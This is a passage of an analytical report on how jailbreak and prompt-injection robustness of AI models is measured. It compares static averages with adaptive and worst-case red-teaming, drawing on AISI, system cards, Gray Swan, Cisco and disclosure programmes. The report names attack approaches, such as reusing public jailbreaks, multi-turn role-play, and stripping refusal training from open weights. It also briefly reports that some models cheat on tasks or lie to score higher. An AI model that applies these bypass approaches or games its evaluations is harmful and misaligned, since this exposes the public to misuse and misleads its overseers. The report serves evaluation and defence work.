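Red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work differently, searching one system at length for new attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. AISI uses "universal" for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, but doesn't give a percentage. The report adds that the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which FAR.AI's test doesn't establish.

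In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak with a public attack the team already knew, while the second took more than seven hours and, according to the written report, a newly developed attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains.

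One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Open-weight models could be jailbroken quickly, because an attacker with a copy can remove the refusal training and switch off any filters.

Davies credits these differences to the companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. He also warns that attackers keep improving and that developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

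He calls time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team's work on one system, and depends on the team's experience, luck, prior knowledge and access to the system. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some mitigations and enforcement during the tests. An outsider would have none of this help and could lose their account, so AISI's hours probably understate the effort a typical attacker would need.

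A newer result allows a rough comparison with FAR.AI's. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. A little later, in the week of June 29, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's finding, and a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, so the two teams may not have attacked the same product. Still, the two results show that "none found" in a static pool is weak evidence about what an expert can do in a working day. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-6 Astra is now significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

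### Classifiers that withstood long red teaming

The best-known commercial safeguard of this layered kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution". An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human red teamers, and Anthropic deployed the system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

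Its 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, also uses signals from inside the main model. Timm and colleagues consider these signals harder to evade in many cases than a filter that reads only text. An attacker can disguise a harmful answer so that a text filter misses it, but the main model still has to represent the harmful content internally to write it.

The thousands of hours of testing are much stronger evidence than a low score on a list of old prompts, but they are the combined total for many people of varying skill. AISI's seven hours came from experts who attack safeguards for a living. Davies reports that his team also worked with Anthropic on the classifiers, found several attacks and helped defend against them. Automated attacks that adapt to their target have since got past such systems.

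Like the research defenses, the classifiers failed against a strong enough adaptive attacker, so they show the same gap in that respect. They differed in the effort required. In the 2025 re-tests, the search program usually found its first success against a research defense within about a hundred queries.

### If everything breaks, what does a worst case tell us?

AISI's record raises an objection to worst-case reporting. If a sufficiently determined attacker breaks every system, the worst-case figure will be close to 100% for all of them, and a yes-or-no verdict no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones:

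| System and domain | Universal jailbreak found? | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of AISI's two models, biological misuse | Yes | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| Later of AISI's two models, biological misuse | Yes | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | Yes | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all tested domains | Yes | 15 minutes, with a public attack |

The middle column doesn't help anyone choose between these systems, and it would not reflect a year of a developer's work on safeguards. It can also lead to bad policy. According to the security company F5, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 under controls that the US Commerce Department had imposed over a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal, and of a kind that affects every deployed model. If that is true, a rule requiring the recall of any model with a known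 jailbreak would apply to every deployed model.

Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier and reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests. This figure measures robustness to one known attack, not to attacks adapted to get past the classifier.

The remedy is to report effort along with success. Let W(B) be the share of harmful requests that the strongest tested attacker gets through after effort B, measured in hours, queries or dollars. A yes-or-no verdict records only whether W(B) ever reaches the threshold. It is more useful to report the smallest B at which it does or, if the safeguard held, the largest B tested. With effort stated, "none found after 1,500 fixed combinations" and "broken after six hours of expert work" can both be true of the same model.

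Security researchers usually refuse to count a slower attack as robustness, and there is another serious argument against giving safeguards credit for the effort needed to break them. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find may take a minute to reuse, and once someone publishes it, others can use it without repeating the search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was jailbroken in 15 minutes partly because someone had already done the work on an earlier model. The effort required therefore depends on which attacks are in circulation at the time, and it can drop suddenly.

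However, even a temporary delay is useful. AISI argues that strong defenses on the most capable systems can give governments and other defenders time to prepare before dangerous uses become cheap and common. A long search also gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. A safeguard can provide both benefits even if it eventually fails, but a verdict of "broken" doesn't reflect them. It also matters that testers continue long enough to see any decline, because Gray Swan, an AI security company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

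The effort needed to break one model may also overstate the effort an attacker needs. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can try another. If several models are capable enough for the purpose, the relevant cost is that of breaking the cheapest one. By FAR.AI's averages, that was $58 in July 2026, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on theirs.

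## Which kinds of figure do developers and public trackers report?

Developers and public trackers publish both averages and results for repeated or adaptive attacks, often for the same model, but the averages are usually easier to find. An OpenAI blog post about GPT-6 Astra illustrated the model's resistance to jailbreaks with a refusal rate on OpenAI's own test prompts. For chemical and biological misuse, the front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how often a single attempt succeeds. Results for repeated or adaptive attacks tend to come later, in a chart, or in words without a rate.

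### OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra

A system card is the document in which a developer describes the tests it ran before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and the company added results for two smaller models on September 22. It contains these results on jailbreaks and prompt injection:

| Test | Attacks | What the figure counts | Previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
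|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks, high-risk biology | Fixed list written by attacker models | Share of attacks refused | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Static jailbreaks, cyber | Fixed list written by attacker models | Share of attacks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive attackers not used in training | Defender's success over all n attempts | Chart | Chart |
| Indirect prompt injection | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | Share of queries on which the model resisted | 96.23% | 99.79% |
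| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1,810 attacks from competitions | Attacker's success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| SecureBio's biology test | Requests the model should refuse | Share refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Internal automated red teaming | Old, varied and new jailbreaks | No rate | – | New jailbreaks found, then mitigated |
| Four outside red-teaming firms | People and programs, with feedback from the filters | No rate | – | No qualifying jailbreak found |

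A higher figure is better for the defender in every row except Gray Swan's. The jailbreak tests in the first three rows attack the model without the product's protective filters, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer of its safeguards. The last two rows cover the model together with its filters, which is closer to what someone trying to misuse it would face. These are the only two tests without a rate.

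### The static list

OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts on the static list to beat earlier GPT models, so the company says those models' low refusal rates are expected and don't represent real traffic. This choice of prompts also makes the new model look better by comparison. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, and the attacks that beat one are unrelated to those that beat the other. On a list containing only attacks that beat the first model, the first would refuse 0% and the second about 90%. The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% therefore probably overstates how much harder Astra is to attack from scratch than the earlier models.

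OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker model that had produced none of Astra's training data, so Astra can't simply have learned that attacker's habits. But the published table pools the results for both halves, so it doesn't show whether Astra did worse on the prompts from the unfamiliar attacker.

The confidence intervals in the table are consistent with about 400 prompts per category. If so, about 34 of the cyber prompts got past Astra's refusal training, and a real attacker could reuse them.

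### The adaptive test

The multi-turn test comes much closer to a worst case. Its attackers read the model's answers and adapt over several turns. OpenAI gives the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, and plots that success rate against n, the kind of curve recommended in the previous section. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

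However, the curve appears only as a chart. The text beside it states that Astra improves on earlier models but gives no number for any value of n. The static results are in a table, with confidence intervals to one decimal place, so anyone quoting a jailbreak figure from the card will almost certainly quote a static one.

### Two injection figures for one model

The card gives two results for GPT-6 Astra on indirect prompt injection, 99.79% resisted and 8.5% broken. The first is equivalent to an attack success rate of 0.21%, about 40 times lower than the second. Three differences could explain the gap.

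OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over queries to the model under attack. If an attacker sends ten queries and only the last one works, the per-query success rate is 10%, even though the attacker got what they wanted. Gray Swan's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attacker's possible goals for the agent.

Repetition can't account for the whole gap. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed at most about 3% of the time. The rest of the difference must come from the attacks and scenarios, or from what counts as an attempt. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks for the internal test, whereas the Gray Swan attacks came from people in public competitions. Astra plausibly resists GPT-Red better than it resists unfamiliar attackers, but the two tests differ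 in too many other ways to prove it.

Even the 8.5% measures repeated draws from a static benchmark, not attacks adapted to Astra. Participants adapted their attacks to the models in the competition months before Astra's release, and Gray Swan then selected 1,810 of those attacks for a fixed list. The figure may therefore be too low for an attacker who studies Astra itself.

Astra's failure rate on the static cyber list also happens to be 8.5%, but there it is the share of single prompts that got past the bare model. The Gray Swan figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries against a version with safeguards on. Quoting both as "ASR 8.5%" would suggest that Astra is equally robust to cyber jailbreaks and prompt injection, which neither test shows.

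### Five figures for biology

Someone who wants to know how reliably Astra declines dangerous biology requests will find five figures in the card:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Severe requests, from synthetic, red-teaming and real-user data | 99.8% |
| Static jailbreaks, severe biology | 98.2% |
| Static jailbreaks, high-risk biology | 97.3% |
| Dual-use requests, from the same data as the severe ones | 97.0% |
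| SecureBio's list of requests that the model should refuse | 82.9% |

The first four figures are OpenAI's and concern the model without its filters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a configuration with safeguards and still recorded the lowest score. Stronger attacks can't explain the lower score, because two of OpenAI's tests consisted of jailbreaks. SecureBio chose its own requests and decided which ones a model should refuse, and its standard may be stricter than OpenAI's policy. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse can vary a lot in risk. So 17.1% is the share of requests that Astra answered when SecureBio thought it should have refused, not necessarily the share on which it gave dangerous help.

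SecureBio also found that Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, so part of its improvement may come from greater caution in general. OpenAI similarly says that the high jailbreak test scores of its smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Red teaming without a rate

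The strongest attacks on Astra appear late in its card, after the long chapter on capabilities. OpenAI's automated red teaming tried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and searched for new methods. One part took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't.

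The old cyber jailbreaks and the variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. But the searches for new methods found jailbreaks that led the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. OpenAI also writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make them difficult to find.

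This is the closest the card comes to a worst-case result, and reporting it is more candid than reporting a near-zero rate would be. But it doesn't show how hard the new jailbreaks were to find, because the first success could have come after 100 of the 200,000 GPU-hours or after 190,000. UK AISI's "six hours" for GPT-5.5 is a much cruder figure, but it gives the effort needed for a success.

The four outside firms had access that ordinary customers lack, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request. OpenAI judged a jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much of the model's ability survived. None of the firms found one that met these criteria. The passage doesn't include their hours or number of attempts, so "none found" has the same weakness here as it did for FAR.AI's static pool. Breaks that fell short of the criteria may also have occurred.

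### How the practice has changed

OpenAI's reporting clearly improved over the nine months to September 2026. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured robustness to prompt injection with known attacks. The test cases came from its training data, and the company acknowledged that they "don't represent a model's ability to generalize to new attacks". By September 2026, it had retired its older injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the results to be useful.

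Google's researchers had included adaptive attackers earlier, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They identify four automated methods for generating attacks and put their detailed non-adaptive results for baseline defenses in an appendix, whereas OpenAI puts the static table first for jailbreaks.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica, the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia but doesn't seem to have favoured Nvidia's models, since Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst prompt-injection result in the press coverage.

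Two of the benchmarks concern help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan attacks each model with jailbreaks, some of them spread over several turns, and defines the score as the "chance of a break within one attempt". The newest reports on the front page give these scores for three models, all from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, possible range over 15 attempts |
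|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.9%–36% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.3%–40% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.2%–62% |

The last column, which Gray Swan did not calculate, applies the repeated-attempt formula to the biological scores. The low end of each range assumes that the model always fails on the same few requests, and the high end assumes that it is equally likely to fail on any request. An attacker who learned from failed attempts could succeed more often than the high end. The ranges overlap too much to tell from the one-attempt scores which of the three models would hold up best against someone who kept trying.

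For prompt injection, the tracker publishes the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon scored best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nemotron scored worst, at 94.3%. Gemini 4 Argon's score allows the attacker 15 times as many attempts as GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% for chemical misuse, so the two figures are not equivalent. Gray Swan's benchmark is now in version 2.0, so its scores may not be comparable with the 8.5% in OpenAI's system card.

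Gray Swan reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so it evidently tested them for longer than one attempt, but the front page shows the one-attempt rate. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

### 2.8% or 26% from the same competition data

Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people attack AI models for prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking. There have been 19 competitions since September 2024, with 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. On the tracker's front page, Gray Swan prints totals for 4,508 red teamers who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks. Here is what those totals give when divided in different ways:

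| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that produced a break | 157,308 ÷ 5.7 million | 2.8% |
| Red teamers with at least one break | 1,179 ÷ 4,508 | 26% |
| Breaks per successful red teamer | 157,308 ÷ 1,179 | 133 |
| Messages per red teamer | 5.7 million ÷ 4,508 | About 1,260 |

The 2.8% is one of the four main figures in this block. The 1,179 appears as a note under the number of red teamers, and the reader has to calculate the 26%.

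Both percentages are correct, but the share of successful red teamers depends on how the breaks were distributed. With the same 157,308 breaks, that share would have been 0.02% if one person had achieved them all and 100% if everyone had achieved at least one. The rate per message would have been 2.8% in either case.

The totals also show that success was uneven among the red teamers. 74% of them never broke a model, but if everyone had sent about 1,260 messages, each with a 2.8% chance of working, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Some probably gave up after a few messages, and others may have kept repeating approaches that didn't work. The 2.8% is therefore an average over a few people who broke models repeatedly and a majority who never did, and it describes neither group well.

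The 26% figure counts everyone who got past at least one model, including the easiest, so it is not a worst-case figure. Someone who broke a weak open model 50 times and never got past a strong one counts as a success. Measuring what a skilled person can do against a particular model would require the results for each person on each model.

It isn't clear which competition the totals describe. They appear under the newest one, Hazard Hunt, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, but they cover 26 models, while Hazard Hunt had 24 and the whole Arena has 147. They may come from one earlier competition or several combined, so it would be wrong to cite the 2.8% or the 26% as Hazard Hunt's result.

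Gray Swan again reports per-attempt figures for the November event. People broke all 24 models, but attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference.

The figures reported from Gray Swan's earlier competitions vary in the same way. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and The Decoder reported that more than 62,000 attacks succeeded (3.4%) and that every system failed. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou described Gray Swan's results both as one policy violation in every 25 chats (4%) and as attack success rates of 100%.

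Gray Swan doesn't always lead with the average. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) announced the results of the 13-model prompt-injection competition that NIST also described with the line "no model came out clean". The paper on that competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI, so the people who build the models know both kinds of result well.

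### Cisco's comparison of single messages and conversations

Public trackers seldom let a reader compare two kinds of attack on the same model. Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits if customers think that models can't protect themselves, published such a comparison in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 470 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt from one message to the next. They calculated an ASR for each:

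| Model | ASR, single prompt | ASR, conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +22 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe when tested with single prompts, but in conversations GPT-5.4's safeguards failed more than twice as often. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would miss this difference.

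Model settings also affected the results. Grok 4.1 Fast's conversation ASR was almost 45 points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. A published rate for the model would mean little without the setting, and people who use a product built on it may have no way of knowing which setting the product uses.

According to the report's subtitle, closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. The word fits Gemini 3 Pro but is too strong for a rise to 11%. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than with single prompts, and Nova Lite's ASR fell by almost 35 points.

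That fall shows that the two columns aren't worst-case figures. An attacker who can send several messages can send the best single prompt first and stop there, so the strongest conversational attacker does at least as well as the strongest single-prompt attacker on the same requests. A lower measured rate therefore means that either the two tests used different requests or the conversational attacks missed a single prompt that had worked. Both columns are averages over the attacks that Conley and Chang ran, although the conversational attackers could adapt.

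The averages hide wide variation between attack strategies. Within each family of conversational strategies, such as role-play or rephrasing a refused request, the gap between the most and least resistant models was 80 to 89 points. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish the ASR for each strategy family with every release, which would show readers which strategy works best on a given model. They also suggest a manual review whenever the single-prompt and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points, which was the case for eight of the 15 models.

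Cisco's figures describe base models without a company's filters or system prompts, so the deployed products may be harder to break. The attacks also covered much milder content than weapons. The single-prompt failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a 2% or 18% ASR on that mixture is very weak evidence of how readily a model would help with a pathogen. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't account for the pattern, because a vendor trying only to alarm its customers would be unlikely to advertise that Amazon's models improved under pressure.

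### What reaches the summary and the news

OpenAI's launch summary for Astra gives no jailbreak or injection rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust" to both, based on offline tests, checks against old jailbreaks and new rounds of automated red teaming. The blog post gives the static cyber figure, 91.5% against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but describes the test only as a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. Readers have to open the full card to learn that the test used a fixed list aimed at older models, or to see the adaptive curve.

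News reports on the launch focused more on Astra's capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's scores on two software exploitation tests, 100% and 42.4%, before discussing OpenAI's stronger protection against jailbreaks.

Coverage of Gray Swan's tracker followed a similar order. iAfrica's article, which draws on TechCrunch's, opens with the rate at which models cheat on tasks, then reports prompt-injection results "within 15 attacks". It mentions the chemical and biological safeguards in one sentence near the end, without a figure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* also draws on TechCrunch's article and mentions those safeguards without a figure.

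Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports injection "attack success rates" of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron, but omits that these are success rates over 15 attempts. Nemotron therefore appears to fail 94 times out of 100, though the same result is possible if a single attack succeeds only about 17% of the time. Readers also cannot tell how good Gemini's 2.3% is, because it is a much better result over 15 attempts than over one.

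## Why do average figures remain the usual way to report safeguards?

There seems to be no published count of how many defense papers or system cards rely only on static attacks, so the claim that averages are the norm rests on examples and the judgment of researchers who know this literature well. Nasr and colleagues list eight works from 2023 to 2025 whose authors tested defenses on fixed sets of known prompts. They include publications by xAI and Meta's Llama team, and the papers that introduced MELON and PromptGuard, two of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke.

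Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, come closest to counting how many evaluations use an adaptive attacker. They reviewed 22 studies of attacks on AI agents, all of which had released code, prompts or data. Seven of the studies had tested a defense, but the review did not count how many of those seven used an adaptive attacker. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy.

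Sweeping versions of the claim go too far, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that every defense of the kind it studies had faced only static benchmarks, but it also mentions that the developers of one of them, Progent, had tested it with adaptive attacks. The paper also reports a small adaptive test of its own, in which Progent held up. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6%. The test used one small open model and one attack template, so it is weak evidence of how Progent would do against a strong search for attacks.

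Some papers on new defenses now include adaptive attacks, but *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) still describes such testing of web-browsing agents as "limited in scope". The evidence suggests that averages over fixed attacks are the most common figure and the easiest to find, though researchers also publish others.

### Adaptive tests cost more

In the benchmark for web-browsing agents, the researchers refined their attacks separately for each defense, starting each search from scratch. Testing ten defenses this way takes ten searches, whereas a fixed list of attacks can be reused on all ten with little extra work.

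The work also needs skilled people. Nasr and colleagues consider human red teamers the best source of tailored attacks, but note that testing with many people is expensive and that their skill varies widely. The show notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, estimate that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. AISI took six hours for GPT-5.5, so the time depends on the team and the model. Even a few days of expert work on every release would cost far more than running a list of attacks.

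Cost can't be the whole explanation. The search program that broke most of the 12 defenses usually found its first success within about a hundred queries. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since they are often best placed to find the weaknesses. That costs far less than a public competition. OpenAI had already paid for its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra, so it must have had another reason for not publishing a success rate from it.

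Adaptive testing should also be getting cheaper. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI agents can now automate much of it. But Jain and colleagues point out that an AI attacker's own refusals can limit it, so developers still need people to try the strategies that such attackers avoid.

### Fixed lists make comparison easier

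Another explanation is that a fixed list of prompts gives every model the same test, whereas in an adaptive test each model faces different attacks. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking, used 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red teamers. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any particular model, so that the list wouldn't favour one. A colleague who had seen none of the models' answers chose the final set.

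This kind of comparison is useful. *RAISED* compares its defense with SecAlign++, which also trains the model to resist injections. On one small open model, both defenses cut the ASR on AgentDojo to about 1%, but SecAlign++ lowered the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks by 7 points, while RAISED lowered it by only 1 point. That difference doesn't depend on the attacks, so it would hold even if an adaptive attacker broke both defenses, though the tie at 1% might not.

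Shared benchmarks also help keep average figures in use, because new benchmarks can follow the conventions of earlier ones. RAISED's developers define the attacks they consider as static, in line with three existing benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe the test that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. They acknowledge that ASR varies from run to run and may reflect only one setting of an attack. Maple was also the first author of the study of PAIR and bijection learning that made the second criticism. The team kept ASR anyway because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work.

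However, giving every model the same attacks doesn't make the test equally hard for all of them. Scale AI acknowledges that its red teamers had practised mostly on three models. Those models might have seen similar attacks in training and learned to resist them, or the red teamers might have known their weaknesses better. Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful over time, because developers can train on public prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity", and Scale AI has marked its ranking as deprecated since January 2025.

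Static comparisons can also misrank defenses, as AutoAttack showed for image classifiers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* warns that a defense chosen for its static score can fail once an attacker optimizes against it.

Testers can compare models fairly without a fixed set of attacks by running the same search program, with the same budget, against every model, as Croce and Hein did for images. Each model then faces different inputs but an equally capable attacker. Jain and colleagues warn that companies can change their models and default settings, which makes any test of a commercial model hard to repeat exactly, whether or not the attacks are fixed.

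### Developers test their own safeguards

Researchers who propose a defense usually test it themselves, and a low attack success rate helps them publish the paper or sell the product. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an outside evaluation of several defenses, found them less successful than their developers had claimed. Adaptive attacks explain only part of the gap between reported and real robustness, because StruQ and SecAlign were also vulnerable to existing attacks, though adaptive attacks did better.

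These results are consistent with bias but don't prove it. A developer who honestly believes in a defense may stop looking once a few attacks have failed. The rate can also change with the model and task, as it did in the re-tests described earlier.

Companies have a more direct incentive. In the podcast *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics they don't publish. They argue that lenient grading benefits developers, who like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave says that one developer responded to a report of a serious universal jailbreak with "that's not on our roadmap", while another gave the same kind of output its highest priority. FAR.AI tests models for developers, so Gleave has an interest in more outside testing, but the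 disagreement between the two companies shows that their grades aren't interchangeable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a company documents its model's risks, the record might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This gives companies a reason not to write down worst-case results, though there is no direct evidence that any company has left one out for this reason.

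Some developers do publish unflattering figures. Anthropic reported that adaptive prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*. Incentives probably influence which figure a company puts first, as in OpenAI's system card for Astra, more than whether the others exist.

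### Strong attacks are risky to publish

Safety concerns can also lead researchers to publish averages. For the MLCommons benchmark, which used 12 known attacks on eight open-weight models, Maple, Yucel and colleagues publish the broad categories of attack but withhold the specific attacks, the prompts and the code. They do this partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from training on the test. They keep the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

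They are similarly cautious about the results themselves. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models tested, which would rule out a worst-case figure for a named model. They note that benchmark findings can show attackers which systems are vulnerable, and no one can recall or patch an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

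Other researchers weigh these risks differently. Nasr and colleagues published their methods because they thought it was more dangerous to let people deploy defenses that only seem robust than to publish them. FAR.AI names the models that broke in each weapons domain. Secrecy also makes testing harder, since most teams that build adaptive attackers don't share their code or models for fear of misuse. According to Kurakin and colleagues, other researchers can therefore re-run almost none of these attackers when a new model comes out. They often have only a fixed list of attacks to test with.

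The danger comes mostly from publishing the attack itself, because readers can't learn how to repeat it from a success rate or the number of hours it took. AISI publishes the time its red teamers needed but not their methods. The risk of spreading an attack is therefore a good reason to withhold prompts, but a much weaker reason to withhold the success rate.

### Few safe ways to report a jailbreak

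People outside the companies who find strong jailbreaks often can't report them safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting them. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before publishing their findings. The agreements also leave it unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

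Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

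Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic pays no reward for reports, and the channel covers only cyber misuse.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcome programmes that reward people for reporting safeguard bypasses, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable effort. The two bodies also leave open how to judge the severity of a jailbreak and how public the programmes should be.

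These obstacles keep many strong attacks out of public view, so published figures reflect the attacks that people are free to discuss. The obstacles don't explain why companies rarely publish totals, because companies can count the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body, modelled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988, that would publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Outsiders would learn about serious failures without seeing the prompts.

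### What averages do well

Averages also remain common because they are useful for some tasks, such as checking whether an update has damaged a safeguard. If the ASR on the same prompts, scored by the same judge, rises from 1% to 6% after a change to the model, the developer can learn within hours that something went wrong. A new round of expert red teaming would be slower, and a difference between two rounds might come from the experts rather than the model.

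Comparing averages over time only works if the test stays the same. MLCommons measures how much attacks raise the share of unsafe answers. The average increase was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of its benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0, where attacks raised the share from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the drop as evidence of safer models, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions. For the three smaller models in the new version, the increase was about 21 points, close to the old result.

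An average also has a margin of error that can be calculated from the sample. If 34 of 400 prompts get through, the attack success rate is 8.5%, and the 95% margin is about 2.7 points either way. A worst-case figure is uncertain mainly because of the attacks that nobody tried, and no such calculation covers those.

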